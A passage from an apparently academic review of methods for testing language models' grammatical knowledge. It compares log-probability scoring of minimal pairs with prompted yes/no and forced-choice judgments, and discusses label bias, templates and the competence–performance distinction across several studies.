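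Song and colleagues object that GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways besides access to their own internal states. A Llama model learning about Llama's behaviour starts from the same weights that produce that behaviour, which may make the patterns easier to learn. Their own test needs a second model nearly identical to the first. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, this would mean training a version of Llama with a different random seed to predict the original. If the original still predicted itself much better, the case for introspection would be far stronger.

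The two studies also contradict each other less directly than their titles suggest. Binder and colleagues found little self-knowledge before fine-tuning, which agrees with what Song and colleagues found without any fine-tuning. The result without fine-tuning is the relevant one for minimal-pair tests, because researchers who ask a model which of two sentences is better don't normally train it first to predict its own behaviour.

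Part of the dispute is about what counts as introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models to reason about their own temperature, a setting that controls how random each token choice is. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition while failing this one. A model that works out its temperature from the style of its own text fails the stricter definition because anyone else could read the same text.

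### Newer models and other kinds of pair

Pasternak (October 2026) compared the methods on 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. His 282 pairs test whether a model emphasizes the right word in context. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Both answers are grammatical, so the model has to use the question to choose between them. Pasternak marked emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics, giving 2,256 pairs.

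Log-probabilities beat chance in every model, and in the smaller models they also beat both kinds of prompt. As the models grew, the prompts caught up, and the forced choice generally did better than the single-sentence question. Song and colleagues found the same pattern, but here the reversal came at a much smaller model size. With at least one of two prompt wordings, the forced choice was significantly more accurate than log-probabilities in Qwen3.5 27B and, by a wide margin, in the Gemma 4 models with 12, 26 and 31 billion parameters. Only the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model showed this advantage with both wordings, so testing a single wording could have missed it in the other three.

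Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise a word unless the text already contains emphasis. Each sentence of a pair contains one emphasised word, so this effect cancels out only if emphasis is equally unexpected in both positions. A model may, for instance, give emphasis a higher probability near the end of a sentence. In a forced choice, the emphasis is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to predict it.

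To test this, he replaced the usual markers around the emphasised word with random strings of symbols that no model would write by itself. Accuracy fell under both methods, but proportionally more for log-probabilities. The forced choice did significantly better than log-probabilities in more than twice as many cases as before. This supports his explanation and suggests that the model size at which prompting becomes more accurate depends on the material. Log-probabilities may remain more accurate up to a larger model size for sentences in an ordinary style than for text that models seldom write.

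Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that even small models usually scored higher with prompts than with log-probabilities. The study applies Hu and Levy's design to scalar implicature, in which using a weaker word implies that a stronger one does not apply. Someone who hears "The movie is good", for example, may conclude that it is not excellent. Cho built 100 sentences for each of 60 word pairs like "good" and "excellent", and tested three Flan-T5 models and three Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the Qwen models, log-probability scores were very low, while some forced-choice scores approached 100%. The two methods correlated only weakly, mostly at 0.10 to 0.25.

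The design probably exaggerates the gap by lowering the log-probability score and raising the prompted one. Cho compared the log-probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" as continuations of "The movie is good". The expected sentence has an extra word, which tends to lower its probability, and people may also be more likely to follow "good" with stronger praise than with a denial of it. In the forced choice, the correct sentence was always number 1, so a model that favoured "1" would score close to 100%, whatever it had learned about implicature. The low correlation is consistent with the other studies, but the higher accuracy of prompting is weak evidence that it is the better method.

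The evidence is mostly from English. The largest model tested from 2024 has 405 billion parameters, but the largest from 2026 has only 35 billion. The strongest closed models aren't covered, because outside researchers can't compute their string log-probabilities. For prompted judgments, all these studies measure the probability of a short answer. A current model that reasons at length before it replies might answer differently, and its answers could match its log-probabilities more closely or less closely.

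## Why can a model rank a pair correctly and still answer the question wrongly?

In a prompted judgment, the model has to predict an answer token such as "1" or "Yes", and getting that token right takes more than grammar. Suppose the prompt contains "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the version with "is", and the question is which one is grammatical. The model has to:

- treat the text as a question, with an answer coming next
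- take "grammatical" in the linguist's sense, not as "true", "sensible" or "well written"
- keep track of two nearly identical sentences and find the difference
- connect the better sentence with its number, and make that number the more probable one

A failure at any of these points can produce a wrong answer. Log-probability comparison avoids them all because the tester reads the sentences' probabilities and compares them. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) also separates the ability to give a judgment about a sentence from having the distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical.

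The word "grammatical" can itself lead to wrong answers. A model might reject "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" because ideas have no colour, which makes the sentence nonsensical but not ungrammatical. Asking about one sentence at a time removes the need to compare two, but the model then needs a standard for how good a sentence must be to get a "Yes".

### Task demands

Developmental psychologists have the same problem with children, who may fail a test because they misunderstood the question or forgot part of it. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. Hu and Frank (2024) apply the idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They distinguish task demands from plain difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but turning the sums into word problems adds a demand, because a child who can add may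 still misread the story.

Hu and Frank predicted that added demands would hurt weaker models more than stronger ones. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families. The pairs were 650 items from BLiMP and a set that Hu and other colleagues had built from materials in an earlier study by Dentella and colleagues. The prompt asked which sentence was "more grammatically correct in English" and told the model to answer 1 or 2. They showed each pair in both orders.

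Log-probabilities generally gave higher accuracy than the prompt. Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If accuracy is 80% with log-probabilities and 60% with the prompt, the gap is 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98. Accuracies of 98% and 95% give almost the same gap, 0.95, although they are only three percentage points apart. Log odds are useful here because a gap in percentage points necessarily shrinks as both methods approach 100%.

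Even in log odds, the gap was smaller for larger models, as predicted, but the evidence for grammar is thin. The interaction between size and method only just reached significance (p = 0.046). In the Pythia and OLMo families, the gap hardly changed with size, and prompted answers were close to chance throughout. There was only one Mistral model. The evidence that the gap narrows within families therefore comes from two Gemma models and three Llama 2 models.

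Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints (versions saved during training) of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The probability of a passage's correct last word levelled off early in training when they read it directly, but kept rising for longer when they asked the model what word would come next. Similarly, the model could pick the right answer to an analogy from a list earlier in training than it could produce it. They didn't repeat this with grammar, because even the finished OLMo model did poorly on the grammar prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether models learn to rank minimal pairs before they learn to answer questions about them, though this is plausible.

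These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024, none of which were instruction-tuned. Current assistants have been trained extensively to answer questions, and for some larger models prompted judgments are now more accurate than log-probability comparison. The gap that Hu and Frank measured should not be assumed to apply to current assistants.

Hu and Frank had no separate way of measuring task demands, a weakness they partly acknowledge when they call the concept informal. They counted demands as low when a task resembled the model's training or limited the possible answers. But log-probability comparison also depends on message probability, which is unrelated to grammar, so a question about grammar may be the purer test for loosely matched pairs.

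### Answering "Yes" to both sentences

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 for the good sentence of a pair and 0.75 for the bad one, and gives "No" the rest. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model accepts both sentences. If it does this for every pair, its balanced accuracy is 50%. Ide and colleagues instead compare the two "Yes" probabilities, which ranks the pair correctly.

The log odds of "Yes" are 2.20 for the good sentence and 1.10 for the bad one. Both are above zero, so the model answers "Yes" to both. Their midpoint, 1.65, estimates the model's general leaning towards "Yes". Subtracting it leaves +0.55 and −0.55, so the model now accepts the good sentence and rejects the bad one. This is the same as raising the cut-off for the probability of "Yes" from 0.5 to about 0.84.

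The new cut-off may not work for other sentences. If another pair has values of 0.70 and 0.50, a cut-off of 0.84 rejects both sentences, although the model again ranks them correctly. Comparing the two values in each pair works in both cases because it needs no cut-off.

Dentella and colleagues had reported a leaning towards "yes" in 2023. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, checked whether it is general. They tested 16 open models, four each from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned. Their questions were about the world, not about grammar. One set of 2,100 asked about properties, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" The other, with 2,056, gave a sentence of context first: "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?" In both sets, half the right answers were "Yes",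 so they could measure bias by counting:

bias = (number of "Yes" answers − number of "No" answers) / number of questions

A model that answers "Yes" to 700 of 1,000 questions and "No" to 300 has a bias of +0.4. One that always answers "No" has a bias of −1.

Most models were biased towards "Yes" or "No", but the direction varied with the questions and the prompt. When the prompt contained only the question, all four families favoured "Yes" on the questions about properties. On the questions with context, MPT, Qwen and OLMo favoured "No". Adding an instruction and two worked examples also reversed the direction in some cases. Models of the same family were biased in the same direction on a given set and prompt, and instruction-tuned models were less biased on average than their base versions. A tester therefore has to measure the bias on the questions and prompt in use, rather than assume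 its direction from an earlier study.

Bhatt and Ivanova tried two corrections. The generic one measures the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" without a question and subtracts them from the log-probabilities after each question. The specific one uses four fifths of the questions to calculate the average lead of "Yes" over "No", subtracts that lead from the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been corrected. The table gives the changes relative to the uncorrected answers. A change in bias of −100% means the bias is gone, and a change beyond −100% means it has reversed.

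| Questions | Prompt | Generic: bias | Generic: accuracy | Specific: bias | Specific: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | Question only | −151% | −13% | −102% | +1% |
| With context | Question only | −136% | −6% | −91% | +2% |
| Properties | With examples | −56% | +2% | −93% | +7% |
| With context | With examples | −208% | −1% | −106% | +5% |

The specific correction removed nearly all the bias every time and raised accuracy a little. The generic correction was unreliable. In the last row, it left a bias about as large as the original but in the opposite direction. A model's predictions at the start of an empty text are evidently a poor guide to its bias after a particular kind of question.

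To apply the specific correction, a tester only needs to know that half of the questions should get a "Yes", not the right answer to any one of them. Minimal pairs meet this condition by design, so a tester could use the correction to judge single sentences. If both sentences of a pair receive the same correction, it can't change which one has the stronger "Yes". The gains in accuracy are also fairly small, which suggests that most of these models' mistakes had other causes.

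### Preferences for a label or a position

A forced choice has no "Yes" to favour, but a model can favour the label "1" or the sentence that comes first. Take a strongly biased model that gives "1" a probability of 0.95 when the good sentence comes first and 0.90 when it comes second. Write m₁ and m₂ for its log-probability margins in favour of the right answer in the two orders:

m₁ = log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

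m₂ = log(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.20

Half the sum of the margins is 0.37, which is the model's preference for the good sentence. Half the difference is 2.57, its preference for "1". When the order changes, the first preference follows the sentence and the second stays with the label. Averaging the margins therefore cancels the label preference, however large it is. The same answers get very different scores under different rules:

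| Scoring rule | Result for this pair |
|---|---|
| Good sentence first only | Right |
| Good sentence second only | Wrong |
| Accuracy averaged over both orders | 50% |
| Average margin | Right |
| Same sentence chosen in both orders | No |

Hu and Frank used the rule in the third row. It stops a model from benefiting from its bias, but it doesn't recover the model's underlying preference. Some of the near-chance results for their Pythia and OLMo models could therefore come from a bias toward one number.

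Swapping the sentences doesn't show whether the model favours the label "1" or the first position, because the first sentence is always labelled "1". A tester can separate the two by adding prompts in which the sentence labelled "2" comes first. These prompts help find the source of the bias but aren't needed to cancel it.

Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, measured how common such preferences are. They gave 19 open models 1,444 Ukrainian pairs, each in both orders, and scored the prompted answers by the average margin. They also reported order consistency, the share of pairs for which the model chose the same sentence both times. Picking at random would give about 50%. Ten models scored below 5%, which means that they named the same letter on nearly every pair, whichever sentence it stood for. Some of the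 results:

| Model | Training | Log-probabilities | Forced choice | Order consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Base | 74.0% | 60.4% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Instruction-tuned | 72.2% | 65.8% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Instruction-tuned | 57.8% | 52.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Instruction-tuned | 76.6% | 73.1% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Base | 80.1% | 84.6% | 19% |
| Lapa 12B (adapted to Ukrainian) | Base | 88.9% | 75.8% | 0% |
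| Lapa 12B (adapted to Ukrainian) | Instruction-tuned | 88.6% | 98.6% | 57% |

A large preference for one letter, on top of a smaller preference for the good sentence, explains both the low consistency of the Gemma 3 12B base model and its 84.6% accuracy. If the model answered by position alone, its two margins would be equal and opposite. Under the scoring rule that Babarytskyi and colleagues use, the margins would then average to zero apart from noise, and the model would get about half the pairs right. Its higher accuracy is evidence against their conclusion that, when consistency is low, the prompted score measures the strength of a model's preference for a position, not its grammar.

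The preference that remains after averaging over both orders depends on the sentences, but not necessarily on their grammar. Averaging doesn't remove a preference for shorter sentences or more common words, because it favors the same sentence in either order. Inconsistency between orders also still matters to anyone who asks the model only once. With Gemma 3 12B, the answer to 81% of the pairs depended on which sentence came first.

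Babarytskyi and colleagues also report accuracy on the consistent pairs alone. It averaged 81.0% across models, against 67.6% on all pairs, but it overstates what the models can do. A model is consistent only when its preference for one sentence outweighs its preference for one answer letter, so counting only consistent pairs excludes the hard ones, where its preference between the sentences is weak.

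They attribute consistency to instruction tuning rather than size. No base model reached 20% consistency, even at 12 billion parameters. But three of the ten least consistent models were instruction-tuned, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, so tuning alone wasn't enough either. Of six multilingual models available in both base and tuned versions, five got fewer pairs right by log-probability after tuning. In Gemma 2 2B, that accuracy fell slightly while order consistency rose from 0% to 46%. Tuning had made the model better at answering the question but not at ranking the sentences, as one would expect if these are separate skills.

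A preference for a label isn't the only cause of wrong answers. Gemma 3 4B was among the four most consistent models, yet on 10.4% of pairs it was right by log-probability and wrong when asked, even after averaging. The reverse happened on 6.9%. For the other three models, McNemar's test, which only checks whether the two kinds of disagreement are about equally frequent, found no significant difference between the methods. Babarytskyi and colleagues describe this as agreement, but the test would also find no difference for a model with 10% of its pairs in each group, even though the methods would disagree on a fifth of the pairs.

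### When the written answer differs from the first token

So far the model has written nothing, and the tester has only compared the probabilities of two labels. Suppose the model gives these probabilities to the first token of its reply, and the last column shows how often it goes on to choose sentence 2 after each opening:

| First token | Probability | Ends by choosing sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
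| Sure | 0.90 | 80% |
| The | 0.08 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.002 | 100% |

Comparing the two labels' probabilities favors sentence 1 by two to one, but the model would choose sentence 2 in about 79% of its written replies (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.002). The labels together have only 0.6% of the probability, so which label is more probable has almost no effect on the written answer. Testers can detect this problem by reporting the permitted labels' total probability.

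Besides the mismatches between first-token and written answers to multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues found that the first-token answers changed more with the format of the prompt and favoured particular options more strongly. *Look at the Text* (2024) altered the questions in various ways and again found the written answers more stable. In Mistral, the only model tested whose first tokens matched its written answers, the two methods were about equally stable. Some of the label bias in studies that read only the first token may therefore disappear when the model writes its answer out. Babarytskyi and colleagues read only the probabilities of the two letters and note that free-form answers might behave differently.

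*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports newer evidence from an experiment that forced models to begin their solutions to mathematics problems with less probable tokens. The base version of Gemma 4 31B solved 70% of the problems when it began with its most probable token and 55% when it began with its twentieth most probable. The instruction-tuned version gave its most probable token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth about 3 in 10 million, but its accuracy was almost the same with either. In that model, the probability of an opening token reflects how the model usually phrases its solutions much more than the quality of the answer that follows.

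This result is only indirect evidence about minimal pairs, because it concerns the opening phrase of a maths solution rather than an answer label. It does suggest that the problem persists in stronger models. If a tuned model almost always starts its answers the same way, and not with a label, the tester is comparing two tokens that the model would almost never write first.

### Competence or performance?

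Linguists have long distinguished between competence, what a speaker knows about the language, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Most people stumble over "The dog the boy the teacher scolded owned barked", but with time and a pencil they can work out that the teacher scolded the boy, the boy owned the dog and the dog barked. They know the rules but stumble because their working memory is limited.

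Hu and Levy suggest drawing a similar line in language models, between competence, which lies in the probabilities a model gives to sentences in isolation, and performance, which lies in its answers to prompts. On this view, a model that ranks a pair correctly but answers wrongly has the knowledge and fails to use it. Katzir had rejected the distinction for language models in 2023, writing that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". As Hu and Levy read him, a model's next-token probabilities follow entirely from its weights and the preceding text, so nothing like tiredness or a shortage of memory can stop it from using what it knows. He added that extra time doesn't help a model the way it helps a person.

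Order effects are a problem for Katzir. When swapping two sentences changes a model's verdict, its knowledge of the rule can't have changed, because its weights and the pair are the same. Counting the preference for a label as part of the model's competence would make competence cover everything the model does, and a wrong answer would no longer show that the model lacks the grammatical rule. Katzir's own example has this problem, because he gave ChatGPT two sentences in only one order, with the bad one second, and it chose the second. But he also cited tests in which four other models failed on the same rule.

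His claim about time has not held up well either. He told GPT-3.5 to think longer about a sentence like the one with the dog, and it apologised and repeated that the sentence made no sense. But a model does more computation on a problem only if it writes more tokens, and GPT-3.5 didn't work through the sentence. Hu and Levy point out that models can correct errors when they write out their reasoning first, or when the prompt contains worked examples. The examples are weaker evidence, because they might teach the model something new. Written reasoning adds no outside information, so an improvement from it looks much like a person doing better on a problem when allowed to use pencil and paper.

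Katzir's claim is easier to defend if he means the architecture. Linguists who separate competence from performance usually assume that people have a grammar and separate mechanisms that put it to use. Nobody builds such a division into a language model. Slides by Katzir (2026) still list competence and performance under "architectural considerations". A model without this division could still fail a prompt for reasons unrelated to grammar, so the architectural claim is compatible with Hu and Levy's warning about failed prompts.

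Their warning is well supported, but their proposal about where competence lies is not. If a model answered by imperfectly using the knowledge in its string probabilities, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match a similar model's. Song and colleagues found no sign of this. Its answers should also not regularly be more accurate than its probability rankings, but the instruction-tuned Lapa model got 98.6% of the Ukrainian pairs right when asked and 88.6% by log-probability. On at least a tenth of the pairs, therefore, its answer was right and its ranking was wrong.

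Many of those pairs must involve the vocative, which standard Ukrainian requires when addressing someone. "Oleh, come in" should be "Olezhe, zaidy", not "Oleh, zaidy". The tuned Lapa model ranked only 58% of the 300 vocative pairs correctly, but it must have answered at least 93% of them correctly, since it gave only about 20 wrong answers in the whole test. Length is probably part of the reason, because the vocative forms have more tokens on average. In the base version of Lapa, dividing by the number of tokens raised accuracy on these pairs from 56% to 95%. Anyone who thinks a model's competence lies in its string probabilities has to decide which of these two figures measures it.

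*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* also raises the older problem that a difference in probability might reflect which sentence is more likely rather than which is grammatical. The probes for grammaticality in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* suggest the hidden states as a third place to look for competence, although nobody has shown that the model uses what the probes find there.

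Pasternak considers two other readings. The first is that prompted answers draw on facts about language, while string probabilities reflect the linguistic ability that linguists care about. Even perfect answers would then show little about that ability. He prefers the second reading, in which the two methods test different halves of a model's ordinary work. A model has to interpret the text it receives as well as produce new text, and it may not use the same knowledge for both. On this reading, a prompt differs from a probability comparison because it makes the sentence part of the input instead of the output, and because it requires an explicit judgment.

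A test that changes only one of these would help decide between the readings. Pasternak suggests prompts that aren't about language, such as programming tasks. A simpler test uses a noun whose singular and plural are the same. The tester gives the model the sentence "The sheep are in the field" and asks whether there is one sheep or more than one, then repeats the test with "is" in place of "are". A model that answers both correctly has used verb agreement to interpret a sentence, without having to know what "grammatical" means. If the same model fails a forced choice about agreement, the obstacle is probably the question about grammar.

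## Can better prompts or templates close the gap?

Ide and colleagues object that Hu and Levy asked their models fairly plain questions, and that a better-designed prompt might have got better answers. They also suspect that raw log-probabilities understate what instruction-tuned models know, because such models have learned to expect a description of the task. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, scores whole sentences by probability but notes that the best way to test instruction-tuned models is still debated.

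Ide and colleagues compared nine ways of scoring a pair:

- the raw sum, the mean and PenLP, each computed on the bare sentence
- the same three scores with the sentence inside a template
- a template that contains both sentences
- a forced choice between "A" and "B"
- the probability of "Yes" in answer to a single-sentence question

Ide and colleagues used eight open models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, Qwen2 57B and Yi-1.5 34B. The English pairs came from BLiMP and the Chinese pairs from CLiMP, which has 16 sets of 1,000 pairs. Yi replaced Mixtral in the Chinese tests. They wrote five wordings of each template and question, and their main results are averages over the five.

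### How the two best methods work

In-template scoring puts a statement before each sentence. For example, the model receives "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable", then a blank line, then "Many girls insulted themselves". The tester adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, does the same for "\*Many girls insulted herself", and picks the sentence with the higher total. The statement's tokens come first, so they have the same probabilities both times and cancel out. The comparison therefore depends only on the log-probability of each sentence given the preceding statement that it is acceptable.

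The other method reads the model's answer to a question, in four steps:

1. Ask whether the first sentence is grammatically acceptable, and tell the model to respond with Yes or No.
2. Read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token.
3. Divide the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the two.
4. Do the same for the second sentence, and pick the sentence with the larger share.

The division matters because some of the probability goes to other tokens, and the amount can differ between the sentences. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 0.60 and "No" 0.15 for the good sentence, and 0.66 and 0.22 for the bad one. "Yes" alone is more probable for the bad sentence, but its share of the combined "Yes" and "No" probability is 0.80 for the good sentence and 0.75 for the bad one, so the model gets the pair right.

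### Results in English and Chinese

The table shows accuracy on BLiMP in per cent.

| Method | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 tuned | Mixtral base | Mixtral tuned | Qwen2 base | Qwen2 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 79.6 | 77.1 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| Mean | 77.1 | 74.8 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 77.7 | 77.1 |
| In-template sum | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 83.9 | 80.1 |
| Template with both sentences | 71.8 | 61.8 | 72.1 | 68.4 | 62.7 | 58.5 |
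| Forced choice | 77.4 | 81.9 | 76.5 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Share of "Yes" | 73.6 | 88.9 | 84.1 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 86.8 |

The template beat the raw sum in all six models, by 0.4 to 6.4 percentage points. The share of "Yes" scored highest in five of the six, though in the two Mixtral models it beat the template by half a point or less. In the tuned Llama 3, it beat the raw sum by almost 12 points, so for that model a well-chosen prompt more than closes the gap that Hu and Levy found.

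The base version of the same model scored only 73.6% by the same method. With its best wording it reached 77.8%, still below the raw sum. This doesn't show that the method needs instruction tuning, because the base version of Qwen2 has the highest score in the table. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, found that the small Gemma 4 E4B also did poorly when asked the question. On pairs built from common words, it scored 56.4% by share of "Yes", compared with 78.3% by raw sum. A tester therefore has to check each model before relying on its answers.

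Ide and colleagues compare these results with a human accuracy of 88.6%, which the tuned Llama 3 and base Qwen2 slightly exceed. They describe this figure as the majority vote of 20 people, but it is BLiMP's accuracy for individual judges. The majority vote was 96.4% accurate, so the two models did about as well as one person and much worse than the majority vote.

The methods ranked differently in Chinese. In-template scoring was the most accurate method for all six models, at 82.9% to 87.9%, and the raw sum was second in four of them. The share of "Yes" beat the raw sum only in base Qwen2. By contrast, prompts did better than log-probabilities in Hu and Levy's small Chinese follow-up, but their model was trained mostly on English text. Two of the three model families that Ide and colleagues used for Chinese ranked high on a leaderboard of Chinese models.

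Averaging log-probabilities over length, instead of using the raw sum, lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points in English and 9 to 11 points in Chinese. The loss on the Chinese pairs is larger than the gain from the template.

Forced choice did worse than the share of "Yes" in every model except base Llama 3, and worse than in-template scoring in most. A preference for one letter explains part of this. The tuned Llama 3 answered "A" to 73% of the Chinese pairs, though the good sentence was equally likely to be A or B. The template with both sentences did worst in English. It states that sentence A is acceptable and sentence B is not, and the tester compares the probability of the whole text in each of the two sentence orders. Ide and colleagues again suspect that models handle the letters badly. Another, simpler reason may be that both versions of the text contain the bad sentence, so the low probability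 caused by its error appears in both totals and largely cancels. The comparison then depends on whether the model connects the statement with the right letter.

Accuracy varied more with the wording of the question than with the wording of the template. Across the five English wordings, in-template accuracy had a standard deviation of one point or less for every model. For the share of "Yes", the standard deviation reached 2.0 points in the tuned Mixtral, whose best wording scored 87.5% against an average of 84.0%. Cho compared three ways of asking about implicature and found that none was consistently best across models. The average is a fairer figure than the best score, because a tester who picks the best wording after seeing the scores is using the answer key to choose the method.

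### Where the methods fail on different pairs

On BLiMP, scoring by the share of "Yes" was more accurate for most models on subject–verb agreement and on binding, the rules for what words like "him" and "himself" can refer to ("Carlos said that Lori helped him" against "\*Carlos said that Lori helped himself"). In-template scoring was more accurate on ellipsis and on quantifiers ("No boy knew fewer than six guys" against "\*No boy knew at most six guys").

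Token length explains little of this. In-template scoring, like the raw sum, is biased against longer sentences. Across the English pairs, the correlation between a correct result and the number of extra tokens in the good sentence was −0.12 for in-template scoring, +0.09 for PenLP, which overcorrected, and −0.02 for the share of "Yes". The last figure is expected, because the sentence is part of the question and its own tokens aren't scored. But the share of "Yes" had no particular advantage in the sets where the good sentence was longer, so Ide and colleagues leave the difference between phenomena unexplained.

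Rare words also affect the two methods differently. White and Arase rebuilt all 67 BLiMP sets with common words and again with words that occur less than about once in six million. With the rarest words, the share of "Yes" lost more accuracy than the raw sum in syntax (a median change of −4.0 points versus −2.7) and where syntax and meaning interact (−4.9 versus −1.3), although they had hoped it would depend less on how common the words are. The share of "Yes" held up better only in semantics. Neither method lost accuracy on word forms such as agreement. The losses came mainly where the model needs knowledge about a particular word that putting the sentence into a question doesn't supply, for instance that one can "lug" a person but not "loll" one.

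Because the two methods fail on different pairs, Ide and colleagues tried combining them. They ran each method with five wordings, which gave ten sets of predictions. They then drew five of the ten sets, took a majority vote on every pair, and repeated the draw ten times. The combined vote scored 90.2% on BLiMP with base Qwen2, against 89.2% for that model's best single wording. The tuned Qwen2 gained the most, rising from 86.5% to 89.4% on Chinese. Only the tuned Mixtral did worse on English with the combined vote than with its best single wording.

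The balance of votes has to suit the model. Base Llama 3 scored 86.1% on BLiMP with three template votes and two "Yes" votes, but 82.7% with two template votes and three "Yes" votes, which is worse than the template alone. Finding the right balance requires labelled pairs that are kept out of the final score. Voting makes sense when the aim is to pick the better sentence as often as possible, for example when checking text. It is less useful for finding out what a model has learned, because the result can't be attributed to the model's probabilities alone or its answers alone.

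No method did well on pairs in which the bad sentence contains exactly the same words as the good one:

- What reports did Rose hate and James find?
- \*What did Rose hate reports and James find?

Averaged over models and the two best methods, accuracy was 71.6% on sets whose paired sentences differ only in word order and 87.9% on the others. Human accuracy fell less, from 89.7% to 83.1%. Ide and colleagues suggest that the models are insensitive to word order, but this is too general. All eight models that Leivada and colleagues tested gave far lower probabilities to the sentences ending in "water cold", which also differ from the originals only in word order. A swap of neighbouring words may be easy to detect, while the example about Rose breaks a restriction on where question words can come from. Both methods did worse than people on such restrictions in every model, so the difficulty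 may come from the construction more than from the reordering. Testing the same restriction using pairs with and without a change of vocabulary would separate the two explanations.

### Does a template still give a plain probability reading?

The statement at the start of a template cancels out of the sum, but it still changes the probabilities of the words that follow. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) measured how far earlier text can shift a model's preference. They put the same passage before both sentences of a pair, lengthened it step by step to about 1,000 tokens, and compared accuracy with and without it. The models were GPT-2 and five OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, and most of the pairs came from BLiMP.

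| Text before the pair | Largest change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | Almost none |
| Good sentences from other BLiMP sets | Slight rise |
| Good sentences from the same set | Up to 20 points higher |
| Bad sentences from other sets | Up to 20 points lower |
| Bad sentences from the same set | More than 70 points lower |

The last two figures are for the largest OPT model, which was affected most. After several hundred tokens of sentences that all broke the same rule, it reliably preferred the sentence in the pair that also broke that rule. The model could still tell the two sentences apart, since it could not otherwise have chosen the wrong one so consistently. Shared words and similar sentence structure between the passage and the pair explained little of the effect. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models pick up, among other things, whether the sentences in the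 passage are acceptable.

The bare sentence is therefore only one context among many. A template is far shorter than these passages, and the models are old, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over. But a statement that the next sentence is acceptable would probably push the model towards acceptable sentences, much as a run of acceptable examples does.

Bayes' rule shows what the push consists of. Write T for the statement that the sentence is acceptable:

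log P(good | T) − log P(bad | T) = [log P(good) − log P(bad)] + [log P(T | good) − log P(T | bad)]

The first bracket is the ordinary log-probability margin. The second measures how much better the statement fits the good sentence than the bad one, which is close to what a yes-or-no question asks. A language model's probabilities need not follow the rule exactly, because the model only predicts the sentence from the statement, but the formula is a reasonable guide to what the score contains. In the earlier example, "\*He went to the store herself" was ten times as probable as "Cordelia went to the store herself" because its message was much more common. With a template, the good sentence scores higher if the statement fits it more than ten times as well as it fits the bad one.

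An in-template score combines a plain probability reading with a judgment. It has the length bias of the first and requires some of the understanding needed for the second, since a model that didn't know what "grammatically acceptable" means would gain nothing from seeing the phrase. Still, the template seems easier for a model to use than a question, since base Llama 3 gained almost 5 points from the template but did badly on the question. The raw score is the right one for claims about what a model prefers without being told what to look for, and a tester who reports the in-template score should label it separately.

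Part of the gain could also come simply from announcing that an example sentence follows. BLiMP sentences are unusual ways to start a text, so any such introduction might make them easier to predict. All of Ide and colleagues' templates mention grammaticality, so their results can't rule this out. Two more templates would test this, one saying only that a sentence follows and the other calling the sentence unacceptable. If what the template says about the sentence matters, accuracy should stay near the raw score with the first and fall below it with the second.

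### Worked examples, stated rules and reasoning

Ide and colleagues gave their models no worked examples, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tried both worked examples and written reasoning, mainly on commercial models. For English, they used the first 50 pairs from each of 20 BLiMP sets on which GPT-4o had scored 90% or less. The models gave a written answer choosing between the two sentences in each pair, and the researchers ran the test with the good sentence first, with it second, and in random order. In some conditions, they added a plain-language explanation of the relevant rule, written by a strong model without example sentences. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

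| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 67.9 | 61.2 | 78.0 | 79.8 |
| Reasoning first | 62.7 | 72.0 | 84.9 | 80.3 |
| Rule explained | 72.5 | 67.3 | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| Rule explained, reasoning first | 78.4 | 86.5 | 92.7 | 95.2 |
| Three worked examples | 65.3 | 73.6 | 94.5 | 97.3 |

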